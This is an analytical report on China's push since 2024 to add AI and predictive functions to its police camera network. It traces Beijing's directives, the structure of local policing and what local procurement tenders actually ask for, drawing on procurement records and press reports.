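# China's 2026 push for predictive policing and the local purchase of AI surveillance

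## China's police camera network before the upgrade

China has the largest surveillance camera network in the world. Local governments installed most of the current cameras in the mid-2010s, and police use them to track people and vehicles, reduce street crime and suppress dissent. In 2024 the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, told forces to upgrade the network and move towards predictive policing, which uses data to estimate where, when or by whom an offence or disturbance is likely so that police can act first. Local governments are now buying artificial intelligence to do this. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times report, reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents and found budgets small enough to suggest that authorities are adding AI functions to the existing network, which has gaps, rather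 than building a new one.

### How the police are organised

The ministry sits under the State Council, China's cabinet. Below it, every province, city and county has a public security bureau, the local police force, and neighbourhood police stations sit below the county bureaus. An urban district has 15 to 20 stations, each looking after 20,000 to 40,000 people, according to *Empowering the Police* (Wang, 2014), a study of how the Communist Party keeps its police chiefs loyal.

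Wang concludes that local police have more reason to obey their local leaders than their superiors in the ministry. Local Party committees dominate the choice of senior police officers. The police body one level up may only offer "suggestions", and if a serious disagreement goes higher, a higher Party committee settles it, not the higher police. The local government also pays most of the police bureau's budget. Local leaders have their own reasons to want cameras, since their promotion depends partly on keeping order, and officials told Wang that a large protest is a "black mark" on a career.

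The ministry can set a goal, but local governments usually have to buy the equipment. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that local governments spend most of the money in most of the categories Beijing itemises, which include public security. Much of that money still comes from the central government, which in 2025 spent 4.3 trillion yuan itself and transferred 10.2 trillion to local governments, according to China's Ministry of Finance (2026).

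In *State of Surveillance* (2020), a study of surveillance purchasing for the Asia Society's online magazine ChinaFile, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg counted more than 8,500 different state and Party buyers in about 22,000 contract awards. About 65 per cent of the buyers had "public security" in their names, according to Batke and Ohlberg's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, also for ChinaFile. The rest included city management offices and the Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commissions, which supervise the police at each level. Each body issues its own tenders, which are public notices stating what it wants to buy, on what terms and up to what price. The bodies also buy surveillance for different reasons. Raoyang county in Hebei, for example, spent more than 191 million yuan on it, apparently to stop a gang that was stealing oil and gas.

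### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The ministry launched two urban programmes, Safe Cities in 2003 and Skynet two years later. Skynet was meant to provide round-the-clock coverage of main streets, schools and business centres, with 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. In 2015 nine state and Party bodies issued the policy behind Sharp Eyes, which extended the cameras to the countryside and was meant to connect rural and urban systems. Shine's *China to install video cameras in key public areas* reported at the time that the target was full coverage of "key public areas" by 2020, with the footage shared with the authorities. Analysts put the cost of this first generation at 300 billion yuan, including hardware and installation.

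Crime was only one reason for the camera network. ChinaFile found that government documents from across the country repeat the same sentence about people who "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". Well before vendors were selling them large AI models, officials wanted to foresee "mass incidents", the official term for protests, strikes, riots and other collective disturbances.

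Local buyers decided what counted as full coverage. Officials in Shishan, a township in Guangdong, set the figure at 100 cameras per square kilometre, twice the density of government cameras in Chicago, and set out to buy enough for 30 per cent of that, according to Batke and Ohlberg's *Cameras and Software*, published by ChinaFile. In Shawan county, Xinjiang, a 2017 feasibility study found that the existing 484 cameras were too few to meet Beijing's 2015 requirements and recommended 4,791. Seventy of these were to have face recognition, and planners assigned fifty of those to mosques.

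Local governments usually bought high-definition cameras of two to four megapixels that sent video over a network. Face recognition cameras cost more, so governments placed them where they expected the best pictures or the most trouble. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought to buy nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple popular with tourists.

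### How the matching worked

Face recognition depended on a police library of photographs of wanted or watched people. Software reduced each face in the library to a set of numerical features. When someone walked past a suitable camera, the software extracted the same features from the live image and compared them with the library. If the similarity passed a chosen threshold, the system raised an alarm. A lower threshold flags more of the people in the library, but also more strangers who resemble them.

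Buyers wanted systems that could handle several lists at once. Police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, asked for five, with a different alarm for each. A Party commission in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system in 2019 with room for 999, each with its own threshold. The lists could hold fugitives and "key persons", whom police single out for special monitoring. Key persons include drug users, released prisoners and petitioners (people who take a complaint about officials or a dispute to higher authorities).

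Face recognition worked well only under certain conditions. A 2017 Yiou Intelligence report on the Chinese security industry put the useful width of a face recognition point at about three metres and advised a face image of at least 100 by 100 pixels. A camera over a crowded square would seldom meet those conditions. This helps explain how Xiqiao, a Guangdong town that ordered 300 face recognition cameras in 2019, classified locations in its plan. Officials labelled places such as security checkpoints, where people line up and a camera can capture them one by one, as "core". They classed pavements and scenic spots, where people wander, as "auxiliary".

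Number plates were easier to read. Cameras at fixed intervals along a road recorded each car's plate and colour, and software could check the plate against a list or earlier traffic. Shawan's planners wanted a checkpoint every three kilometres on highways in the main urban areas and every fifteen in open country. In 2016, one district of Jinan, in Shandong, asked for a system that would text officers whenever a vehicle entered the district for the first time. Drivers alter plates with stickers, so Shishan wanted software that flagged suspiciously similar numbers, and a buyer in Liaoning wanted cameras that could distinguish several thousand car models.

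Police could also trace a person's past movements. An officer could select several stored snapshots of the same person, and the software would use their times and locations to draw that person's route on a map. Olcott reports that the older systems could not search by description and retrieved footage automatically only if there was a matching image. If police had only a witness's description, such as a woman in a red hat, someone had to watch the video to find her.

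Nearly all of this analysis happened far from the street. In a paper on Safe City systems, Huawei, one of the suppliers, describes the standard layout as cameras at the front, routers and switches in the middle, and recorders, servers and analysis software at the back. Cameras of that generation had little computing power, so they sent their video to intermediary servers, which passed it on to central data centres. Video was also collected so that government bodies could share it. The Nanjing municipal video office's *南京市公共安全视频监控建设联网共享技术导则* (2018), the city's technical guidelines for Sharp Eyes, set out a dedicated video network to link Party and government offices from the city down to the residential community. Sending video away for analysis caused delays and made transmission and computing expensive.

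### What the procurement records showed in 2020

ChinaFile's study provides the fullest picture of the old network. Batke and Ohlberg searched the government's central procurement website for notices that contained both a surveillance term and the name of a relevant buyer, such as a public security bureau. They collected 76,375 notices posted from June 2004 to May 2020. For many of these, they could not tell whether anyone had won the contract, so they also made a smaller set of 22,061 notices that announced a winning bidder. About 7,000 notices came with attachments, and a few hundred of those explained at length why officials wanted the equipment.

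Authorities across almost all of China were buying surveillance equipment by the end of the 2010s. The number of purchase notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and in 2019 alone authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought such equipment. These figures are probably too low. ChinaFile found only 176 notices from Xinjiang, where the build-up was most intense, and suspects that officials deleted others after press reports. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), which used the same collection, also found that such documents often disappear from the web without notice.

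Batke and Ohlberg called the coordination of the cameras "partial at best" and their efficacy "uncertain". No single database held the country's surveillance data. The ministry alone had separate systems for fugitives, migrants and the general population, and even an advanced system could lose a target who crossed a county line. Efficacy was hard to judge because tenders record what officials hoped to get, and Batke and Ohlberg could do no reporting on the ground. Police caught the lawyer Xu Zhiyong in February 2020 after he had spent nearly two months in hiding without a mobile phone, and outsiders could not establish whether face recognition had played any part.

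Beijing had known about the fragmentation for years. A supplier told China Trade News (2012) that the first round of city systems had no common technical standard. One took effect that June, and the ministry wanted police video linked and shared nationwide by 2015. In 2015 the central government still complained of "unstandardized networking and sharing", and it set a new target for 2020. The problem persisted after 2020 in at least one district of Shanghai. The Changning branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau states in a 2026 tender, *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造项目招标需求文件*, that its network mainly connects cameras the police built themselves. The network cannot take in cameras belonging to others and shares poorly with the rest of the government, so the branch wants to buy a link to the district's Sharp Eyes platform.

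The network was useful to police even though it was incomplete. Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told ChinaFile that there was "a bit of chaos" but also much standardisation, and that a system built over decades can be effective before it is complete. Journalists who have been tracked tend to agree. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes police who located reporters surprisingly fast in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas, sometimes meeting them at the station or airport. The article also draws on a 2018 Chinese handbook for police data systems, which includes screens from Hunan province that track people through hotel check-ins, train and air travel and phone records. Cameras were one source among several, and these systems were good at finding people the police were already looking for, such as foreign reporters.

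### The fault the upgrade is meant to cure

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College who studies Chinese surveillance, told Olcott that the old system is "reactive" and bad at "divining and understanding the intentions of people not under explicit surveillance". A face alarm goes off only for a face on a list, and a search of stored footage can begin only after something has happened. A person with no record who sets out to hurt strangers may therefore pass every camera in a city without setting off an alarm. Pei thinks a recent series of violent attacks in public places exposed this limit.

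Extra officers could not easily fill the gap. Pei (2024) argues in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* that outsiders overrate the technology, which people can defeat by wearing a mask or switching off a phone. In Pei's view, the Party relies mainly on human labour to watch known or suspected targets. Pei estimates that the political police have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, while East Germany's Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165. Ordinary police stations do much of the routine watching, but they too work from lists of names.

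Predictive policing is supposed to reach people who are not on any list. But the term covers three different activities, which sellers and officials seldom distinguish.

In one kind of predictive policing, analysts use past records to estimate where and when offences are likely, so that commanders know where to send patrols. Chinese police have had staff for this for some time. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes intelligence departments in bureaus from the ministry down to the county, which combine statistical predictions about a community or region with assessments of specific threats. The usual objection is that crime records show only what people reported and what police responded to, not all the crime that occurred, as the American Civil Liberties Union argued in 2016. A forecast built on these records can send officers back to the places they already watch.

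Scoring individuals is more ambitious. Two counties in Gansu wanted software to give everyone caught on camera a daily score, based on things like entering an area for the first time or going in and not coming out. In 2017 police in the Xiangfang district of Harbin asked for a module that would learn from old case files on terrorism and violence and then "make predictions about all people". Scoring comes closest to what Pei says the old system lacked. It also puts innocent people at the greatest risk, because a high score can bring them to the attention of the police.

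The remaining activity is detecting an incident as it begins. Software classifies what is in front of the camera and sends a behaviour alert if the scene looks abnormal. Much of what companies now sell as prediction is this kind of detection. Olcott reports that the new systems "predict and issue alerts for" erratic driving, crowd build-ups, unauthorised entry and suicidal behaviour such as lingering by a bridge. Only the alert for lingering involves much of a forecast, and it looks minutes ahead. The others respond to something already happening, such as a car swerving or a crowd that has formed. Before mid-2020, authorities in Zhejiang and Guangxi were already asking for cameras that would raise an alert when someone paced back and forth or entered a particular space.

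An early alert can help a great deal when someone is standing on a bridge, and an officer can check it against the camera image, which is not possible with a score. The alert lets police react sooner but does not tell them what a stranger intends. Of the three activities, only scoring tries to predict that. The Harbin notice shows that police wanted a scoring module, but it does not show that the module ever identified the right person.

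## The order from Beijing and how it reaches local police

Olcott attributes the 2024 order to a directive in which Wang Xiaohong, the public security minister, called for more advanced AI in surveillance technology. The article gives no title, date or number for the directive, and its text remains unidentified. It may be an internal order that the ministry never published, or "directive" may be a loose name for Wang's public statements that year, at least three of which fit part of the description.

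### The candidates

On 14 January 2024 Wang addressed a national meeting of police chiefs and renewed earlier demands for the "modernisation" of local policing. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's police pledge to build 'new quality combat capacity'*, Wang introduced the phrase "new quality combat capacity" there. Officials had long spoken of the "combat capacity" of the police, but "new quality" was an addition. The meeting also decided that local forces would do more to support front-line officers with big data. The government's short English summary on gov.cn includes none of this. It says Wang urged the police to safeguard political security, maintain social stability and promote reform, and it doesn't mention technology or prediction.

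"New quality combat capacity" adapts "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for economic growth driven by advanced technology. In *The Logical Generation, Scientific Connotation and Practical Path*, a paper from Henan Police College, Chen (2024) argues that police must adapt as economic change creates new conditions of public order. Chen's recommendations cover political education, social governance and building police teams as well as innovation. A force could therefore use the phrase to justify either buying cameras or retraining its officers.

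In March, during the national legislature's annual session, Wang told delegates from Hebei province to speed up the effort, The Star reported, but he did not specify what anyone should buy.

The November candidate for the order is more specific about prevention. On 18 and 19 November, Wang inspected police work in Liaoning province and ordered a comprehensive search for security risks such as social conflicts and disputes. *Senior official urges targeting root causes of security risks* (Central People's Government of the People's Republic of China, 2024) reports that he also asked for more patrols in public spaces, earlier warnings and better "new-quality combat capabilities". Again, there was no published instruction to put AI into cameras.

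A larger meeting, the national conference on public security work, took place in Beijing between these dates, on 28 and 29 May. It was the first since 2019. *Xi urges modernizing public security work* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi Jinping urged the police to modernise and that Chen Wenqing, who heads the Party's central commission for political and legal affairs, told them to spare no effort in preventing risks. A conference of this rank could well have produced internal orders, but Xinhua did not report Wang saying anything about surveillance equipment.

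The January meeting best matches the reported order among the public events. Wang spoke to the people who run the provincial forces, the meeting made a decision about data, and police departments repeated the slogan for months afterwards. The match is only partial because Olcott's account is the only source for the instruction to upgrade surveillance equipment with AI.

### Whether the order answered street violence

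Olcott presents the directive as Beijing's attempt to deal with a rise in sporadic violence. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* states more plainly that the directive followed a string of violent attacks, but it was summarising the Financial Times, so it isn't an independent account.

The dates fit it badly. The table sets Wang's statements beside the main attacks of 2024, with the casualties that Chinese authorities announced.

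| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2024 | Wang introduces "new quality combat capacity" |
| Early March | Wang tells Hebei delegates to speed up |
| 7 May | Knife attack at a hospital in Zhenxiong, Yunnan: 2 dead, 21 injured |
| 30 September | Knife attack at a supermarket in Shanghai: 3 dead, 15 injured |
| 11 November | Driver rams people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, Guangdong: 35 dead, 43 injured |
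| 16 November | Knife attack at a vocational college in Yixing, Jiangsu: 8 dead, 17 injured |
| 18–19 November | Wang gives instructions in Liaoning |
| 19 November | Driver hits people outside a primary school in Changde, Hunan: 30 injured |

Wang had introduced the slogan almost four months before the Zhenxiong attack and ten months before Zhuhai. He had already called for "smart public security" at a meeting of police chiefs in Hangzhou in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *China's police chief urges modernization of public security capabilities* (2023). The central government also began a three-year push that year to set up innovation centres for police technology, with projects on telecoms fraud, drugs, inspections and wireless communication.

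There were earlier attacks in Guangdong in 2023, when a driver killed six people in Guangzhou and a man with a knife killed six at a kindergarten in Lianjiang. Police chiefs may have had such cases in mind in January, but the ministry did not include attacks on strangers among the risks it listed in early 2024. It listed phone scams, offshore gambling, political rumours, "harmful" online information and subversion by hostile forces. The pledge that spring that came closest to addressing such attacks was from Jiangxi, whose police chief promised closer management of mental health services and of risks at large events.

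The November instructions look like a response to violence. Wang went to Liaoning a week after the Zhuhai attack and two days after the Yixing attack. Police had linked the first to the driver's anger over a divorce settlement, and the second to the attacker's failed examination and poor internship pay. The instruction to find disputes early and make sure that closing a case settles the dispute behind it suits attacks of this kind, as do patrols. Technology was one item on the list, and Wang used the same words for it as in January.

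The policy therefore predates the attacks, which probably gave it more urgency and a justification that the public would accept more readily than political rumours. If Olcott's directive is an unpublished document from the last weeks of 2024, it may have been a direct response to the Zhuhai attack, but it would have built on an existing programme.

### From the slogan to "AI+"

Xi gave prevention more weight in a speech to the Politburo on 28 February 2025. In CSIS's English text, *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*, he called for public safety governance to move from "reactive response to proactive prevention". He had used almost the same phrase in his October 2022 report to the Party congress, in a passage on industrial accidents and disasters. In the 2025 speech, he followed it with references to disaster relief, workplace safety,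 food and drugs, cybersecurity and AI safety.

In a separate passage on street policing, Xi called for more community security volunteers and for the "Fengqiao Experience", a Mao-era model in which local people settle disputes before they reach higher authorities. He mentioned modern technology once, as a way to make social governance more effective. He did not order any predictive software, though a police chief could cite the speech in support of it.

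Local forces were already adopting new models by then. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model, to its "City Brain", the platform that combines the city's data. *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that many public security bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction, data analysis and the dispatch of officers. The bureau in Weiyuan county, Gansu, claimed that its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features to help decide where to send police. ASPI warns that agencies and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, since both want to look advanced and in step with national priorities. The announcements are better evidence of what local police thought Beijing wanted than of what their software could do.

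Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI+" initiative in 2024 to spread AI through the economy and society. The State Council (2025) formally set out the policy on 26 August 2025 in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which is addressed to every provincial government and central ministry and covers the years to 2035. Most of the initiative does not concern policing. The China Media Project describes its security component as a system of "pluralistic co-governance" in which people and AI work together, and early warning is one of its functions.

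Universities, state companies and private firms have been filing patents that fit this description. In March 2025, Sichuan University proposed a system that combines video, social media and sensors to send real-time warnings to "grid workers", community staff who each watch over a small block of streets and report incidents through an app. In July 2024, a year before the State Council's document, the software company Inspur filed a patent application for a method of finding patterns in grid workers' reports. A patent costs far less than a working system, and the China Media Project leaves open whether police will ever deploy most of these designs.

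Wang returned to the subject on 22 December 2025, at a national conference on police science and technology. According to Zhitong Finance (2025), the minister told forces to develop and apply new equipment, train specialists and use "digital intelligence" technology to raise new quality combat capacity. Wang also asked for shared resources, technology under China's own control and better "top-level design", the official term for planning a whole system from the centre. The minister was still asking for an overall plan almost two years after the slogan appeared, which suggests that local forces had been buying equipment without a finished one.

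By August 2026 the state magazine Beijing Review was presenting prediction as an established part of Chinese policing. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026) lists "predictive crime prevention" first among AI's uses under the Peaceful China Initiative, the leadership's programme for public order and national security. In one of its examples, models look for signs of fraud, such as frequent video calls from unknown accounts, so that local police can warn a likely victim before any money moves. This is a fairly narrow kind of prediction, and it does not depend on street cameras.

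### How a slogan becomes a purchase

Officials first respond to central orders by repeating their wording. Central texts circulate well beyond the bodies they most concern. In March 2026, for example, the Party committee of Fujian's drug regulator issued a study booklet, *理论学习参考* (2026), that reprinted Xi's recent speeches and the Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Police chiefs have more reason than drug regulators to show that they are following central instructions. Within two months of the January 2024 meeting, provincial and city forces had pledged to use more big data and to get better at predicting risks.

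In Jiangxi, Yuan Qinhua pledged in the Legal Daily newspaper to build a "risk prevention system" and check regularly for risk factors. Yuan was both the province's police chief and a deputy governor, so he could answer the ministry's call and also argue for it inside the government that pays for much of the policing. In Hebei, the police chief of Pingshan county described integrating data as a change from passive to "active, preventive, smart, and integrated" policing. At the county level, the general demand for modernisation had become a demand for connected databases, which a company can supply.

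Other police forces can copy pilot projects. In Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu, police watched 494 cameras around one residential compound from a single "command room". In March 2024 they promised to extend the model to the whole city. Officials can use such a pilot to test a layout, show it to visitors and work out what to write in a tender. The Lanzhou police were running theirs within weeks of Wang's first use of the slogan, so they had probably planned it earlier and then presented it under the new name. The reports of the pilot contain no information on whether it prevented any crime.

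Policy also moves from local governments up to Beijing. Shanghai and Zhejiang had started building digital portals for police work before a national plan for them appeared in 2023. Beijing can adopt what a rich coastal government has tried and ask poorer ones to follow. The "smart policing" campaign of 2017 and 2018 had a similar purpose. NetAskari describes the phrase as a buzzword that helped push provincial bureaus to digitise and merge their records, work that is still unfinished.

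Part of the difficulty is that a local police bureau answers to both a national hierarchy and a local government. Ren Yunhao and Wang Xin, of the People's Public Security University in Beijing, modelled data sharing between police bodies as a game in which each side adjusts its strategy over time. In *价值共创驱动新质公安战斗力发展* (2024), which the ministry funded, they found that the choice of strategy depends on this dual system, known as "combining blocks with sections". The blocks are the local governments and the sections are the national hierarchies. When the ministry asks a county bureau to share data, the county government may prefer to spend the money on something its own leaders will use.

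Written plans bring the policy closer to a budget than pledges and pilots do. The 2023–2025 digital plan for Pudong, a district of Shanghai, says the district's City Brain should try to prevent problems as well as react to them. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, issued a tender for an AI platform to analyse 2,300 video feeds along with data from other sensors. The software was to recognise illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, and the platform could pass its alarms up to the district. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, won the work. Both the plan and the tender predate Wang's slogan, so the slogan did not prompt them.

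Some governments seek suppliers before they write a tender. Xiamen, a city in Fujian, published a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI, with a contact for each. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) presumes the contacts were there to help companies pitch their products. Most of the uses were innocuous, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers mark homework. Several, mainly from district governments, involved predictive policing or surveillance, including AI for the Sharp Eyes cameras and for drones.

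A person familiar with the business of Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, told Olcott that the government had also made it "very clear" to companies that they should put more AI into cameras. Suppliers therefore already have a product when officials look for a way to carry out the slogan. Ji reports that police in Wuxi worked with eight local AI companies to build a squad of patrol robots and robotic dogs. The police plan for the robots to patrol residential areas by themselves and report incidents to the command centre. Such projects also bring business to local industry, which gives a city government a reason to support them even if crime does not fall.

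The local finance department still has to find the money, and a police bureau that cannot get it may just repeat the slogan.

### What local police are obliged to do

Wang's published remarks do not specify a number of cameras, a deadline or a penalty. Their emphasis also varies with the occasion. At another national meeting of police chiefs, in July 2025, Wang talked mainly about supporting economic development and regulating how police treat businesses, according to Xinhua's *Senior official urged public security system to contribute more* (2025). A provincial chief has to work out which of these themes will matter when superiors inspect.

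The AI+ opinions carry more authority because the State Council sent them to provincial governments and ministries as a numbered document, which officials below it are supposed to act on. But "opinions" are a form of policy guidance, and these encourage the use of AI across almost the whole of society, so a police bureau can decide what to buy or whether to buy anything this year. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also posted guidance, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), whose stated purpose is to "regulate and guide" the use of large models in government.

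The ministry has set a much more exact target for police stations. In March 2023 it issued a three-year action plan for them, following one for 2020–2022. According to China Change's *China's Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023), the aim was a police station for every rural village or urban grid block by the end of 2025, which inspectors can check by counting. No comparable national figure for AI cameras has emerged, and local behaviour suggests that there is none. A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that some authorities were reluctant to replace all their old cameras because of the price, and they would probably not have held back if they were under a firm order to replace them.

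Local officials face firmer pressure over results. Some demands are close to absolute. In March 2024, for example, Beijing's police chief spoke of a "bottom line" of no large public gatherings. An official under such pressure has good reason to buy a system advertised as giving early warning, even if no rule requires it. The official can also point to the purchase as proof of having tried if something goes wrong.

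## What the local tenders ask for

Once a police bureau or town government has found the money, it usually has to publish a tender before it can buy. A tender commits officials to a budget and a list of equipment, so it is better evidence of what the upgrade consists of than an announcement about AI.

### How a tender works

In the summer of 2026, Anting, a town in Shanghai's Jiading district, followed the usual steps to get cameras for its Huangdu area. The town government set out the terms in *安亭镇黄渡地区355路监控升级系统服务项目* (2026), a tender document of more than 60 pages.

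The town was the buyer, but the district's procurement centre ran the competition. It posted the public notice on 26 June on the Shanghai government procurement website, which the city's finance bureau maintains. Suppliers had a week to download the full tender document and until 17 July to upload an encrypted bid. The notice listed what the town wanted and when, who could bid, and the budget of 2,143,300 yuan. The full document added the technical specifications, the scoring rules and a draft contract.

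Bidders had to declare that they paid their taxes and had no record of serious offences, and the centre checked them against government blacklists. At least three bidders had to qualify or the tender would fail. A panel of five or more people then marked the bids. At least two-thirds of the panel had to be experts picked at random from a city pool, and the rest represented the buyer.

Price counted for only 10 of the 100 points. The lowest bidder got all ten and the others got proportionally fewer, so a company charging twice as much lost five. The technical plan was worth 22 points, and 14 of those depended on how well the new system would fit the district police's existing image platform and network. Bidders had to describe the current state of those systems, which is much easier for a company that has already worked on them. The timetable also favoured such a company, because service was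 to begin on 1 August, two weeks after bidding closed. A newcomer could hardly put up 359 cameras with poles and fibre in that time, so many of the cameras were probably already there.

Buyers can also influence the choice of equipment by naming brands. In a 2026 tender from Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, the buyer listed Hikvision and its Chinese rivals Dahua and Uniview as reference brands for a video platform, though bidders could offer an equivalent. The winning bidder often doesn't make the cameras itself. After a tender in December 2022, police in Changzhou, Jiangsu, signed a contract with an information technology company to supply Hikvision cameras.

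In Anting, the centre had two working days to publish the result once the town had confirmed the winner, and the two sides then had 30 days to sign. Losing bidders had seven working days to object.

### Purchases outside the open tender

Public bodies can lawfully avoid an open tender in several ways. In a "competitive consultation", the buyer discusses terms with suppliers before they make final offers. The Party's Political and Legal Affairs Commission in Songjiang, another Shanghai district, used this method for a 3.46 million yuan contract, advertised in *平安松江信息中心数据运行服务项目(2026年度)* (2025), to run data services at its "Safe Songjiang" information centre. The Changning branch of the Shanghai police did the same for a new cloud platform. A single-source purchase involves no competition. Xianghuaqiao subdistrict, in Shanghai's Qingpu district, used one to lease cameras for old housing estates.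 All three buyers still put their documents online.

Small purchases are harder to find because, below a certain value, a buyer can follow a simpler procedure and advertise on a departmental website. The Tongliang ship-lock office in Chongqing did this in *12座船闸视频监控增设项目* (2025), for extra cameras at 12 locks costing no more than 127,000 yuan. It gave three working days' notice, and bidders signed up in person on the day. This was not a police purchase, but if a police station bought a few cameras the same way, the purchase would be just as hard to find.

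The Government Procurement Law also exempts purchases that involve national security or state secrets. Outsiders cannot count these purchases, which may well include the most sensitive systems.

Some public documents are hard to find by searching. In an undated hardware list for a system called "City's Eye", the Shanghai Public Security Bureau writes "JK" for *jiankong* (surveillance) and "ZDRY" for *zhongdian renyuan* (key persons). "FKWW" apparently stands for counter-terrorism and "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing and containing protest and other unrest. A keyword search like ChinaFile's could easily miss such a document. Anting's officials wrote "target object" where they plainly meant a face, as in a "target object" wearing a mask.

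### The Financial Times sample

The documents that Olcott reviewed included 12 tenders with budgets from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million yuan per district. The article describes two of them. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system" that detects abnormal behaviour and triggers alerts. The police in Datong issued a long list of Hikvision equipment, including AI cameras that run recognition models on a built-in chip to identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. Distributors, not Hikvision itself, bid for the contracts.

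The article gives no date or project number for either tender, so readers cannot easily look up the originals. Anting's document helps check Olcott's account of this kind of purchase, and its requirements are close to what Olcott found in Datong. The town wanted software that could label people by gender, age group, facial expression, hairstyle, glasses, mask, scarf and type of hat. It accepted 85 per cent accuracy for gender, hair length and whether someone wore a hat, but required 95 per cent for the colour of a person's top. The system also had to handle at least 10,000 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold.

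Behaviour alerts are harder to confirm. Anting asked for automatic detection of traffic incidents such as congestion and illegal parking, but its specifications contain no alarm for loitering, fighting or crowds. It also didn't ask for a way to search video with a written prompt, which Hikvision now sells. Officers would search by uploading a picture or filtering by attributes. Anting, a rich Shanghai town, was therefore buying less advanced software in June 2026 than the leading manufacturer offered, so Yaodu's purchase can't be assumed to be typical.

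Behaviour alerts existed before the upgrade, and the bigger change may be in how many cameras have some kind of recognition. In Anting, 213 of the 359 cameras were "intelligent" models and the rest were ordinary high-definition ones. In 2019, Chongxin county listed only five of nearly 400 for face recognition. Anting is much richer than Chongxin, which explains some of the difference.

Twelve tenders are too few to establish how far the upgrade has spread. China has roughly 2,800 counties, urban districts and other units at that level, so even if each tender came from a different one, the sample would cover only 0.4 per cent. Olcott does not explain how the Financial Times found or chose the documents. A reporter looking for AI surveillance will naturally pick out tenders that mention it, so the share of police forces buying such systems remains unknown. In interviews, industry insiders told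 Olcott that the first installations were concentrated in densely populated urban areas, including zones around military facilities and government buildings. This is plausible but not based on a count.

A tender notice is also published before anything is bought, so it cannot show whether a contractor delivered the equipment. The budget is usually a maximum, and the winning bid may be lower. The tender may fail for lack of bidders.

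Buyers may not test very hard whether the software works. Anting planned to mark its contractor out of 100 on things like keeping 98 per cent of cameras online, answering fault calls within 30 minutes and keeping the machine room free of dust. No marks depended on whether the software recognised people correctly. In the bidding, a laboratory report could earn points for only one of the specification's accuracy figures for recognising people, a 99 per cent detection rate for half-covered faces. Tenders also contain little information about how the police use the systems, such as whom they put on a blacklist or what an officer does after an alarm.

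### New cameras or new software

The small budgets alone are weak evidence for Olcott's inference that authorities are adding AI to the old network. A town with a small budget can still buy a few new cameras, and Yaodu's 900,000 yuan was for cameras as well as software. The lists of what buyers ordered are better evidence.

Other local bodies published budgets in 2026 that can be compared with those Olcott cites. Huating, another town in Jiading, wanted to lease a video system. The Jiading police branch's *嘉定区公共安全视频监控联网平台（2026年度运行维护项目）* (2026) covers upkeep of the district's video surveillance platform. The airport branch of the Shanghai police and the police in Xuchang, a city in Henan, needed hardware.

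| Buyer | Budget (yuan) | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Huating town | 6.5 million | A complete town video system, leased from September 2026 to June 2027 |
| Jiading police | 3.63 million | Maintenance of the district's video platform for 2026 |
| Xuchang police | 2.62 million | Equipment for searching large amounts of video quickly, with storage and network gear |
| Anting town | 2.14 million | 359 cameras with storage and analysis servers, for five months |
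| Shanghai airport police | 1.84 million | Hardware for a new platform to link and share video |

All five budgets are within the range that Olcott found. Only the two towns were ordering street cameras. Anting's cameras had to connect to Jiading's existing police platform, so even Anting was adding to a larger system. Huating's order for a complete system is the closest to a rebuild, but it covers only one town.

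The police purchases were mostly for equipment that the public never sees. Police in Xuchang wanted portable search units for individual officers and machines for the office, all within 90 days of signing. The Shanghai bureau's City's Eye list contains servers, storage and equipment with software installed, but no cameras. The system must take in images from at least 40,000 face-capture points and 40,000 vehicle-capture points.

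The clearest case of AI being added to old equipment is a maintenance contract in Beihai, a coastal city in Guangxi. In the Beihai Public Security Bureau's *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目*, the police wanted to expand software that reconstructs people's movements so that it could take feeds from 9,322 cameras instead of 3,122 and process 24.5 million biometric images a day instead of 7.7 million. This would roughly triple the system's capacity. Someone searching for purchases of AI cameras would probably miss this expansion because the notice is for maintenance.

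Beihai's police gave two reasons: operational needs and the provincial police department's assessments. The Shanghai list shows what such assessments can involve. The ministry checks a sample of face and vehicle cameras every month. Images must arrive within 24 hours from ordinary sites and within two hours from priority sites, and the clock on a camera that captures faces must be accurate to within a minute. Although Wang's published remarks include no target for AI cameras, police forces have to meet fairly exact standards for the data their cameras produce. A force with good cameras can still fail to meet these standards because of its servers and software.

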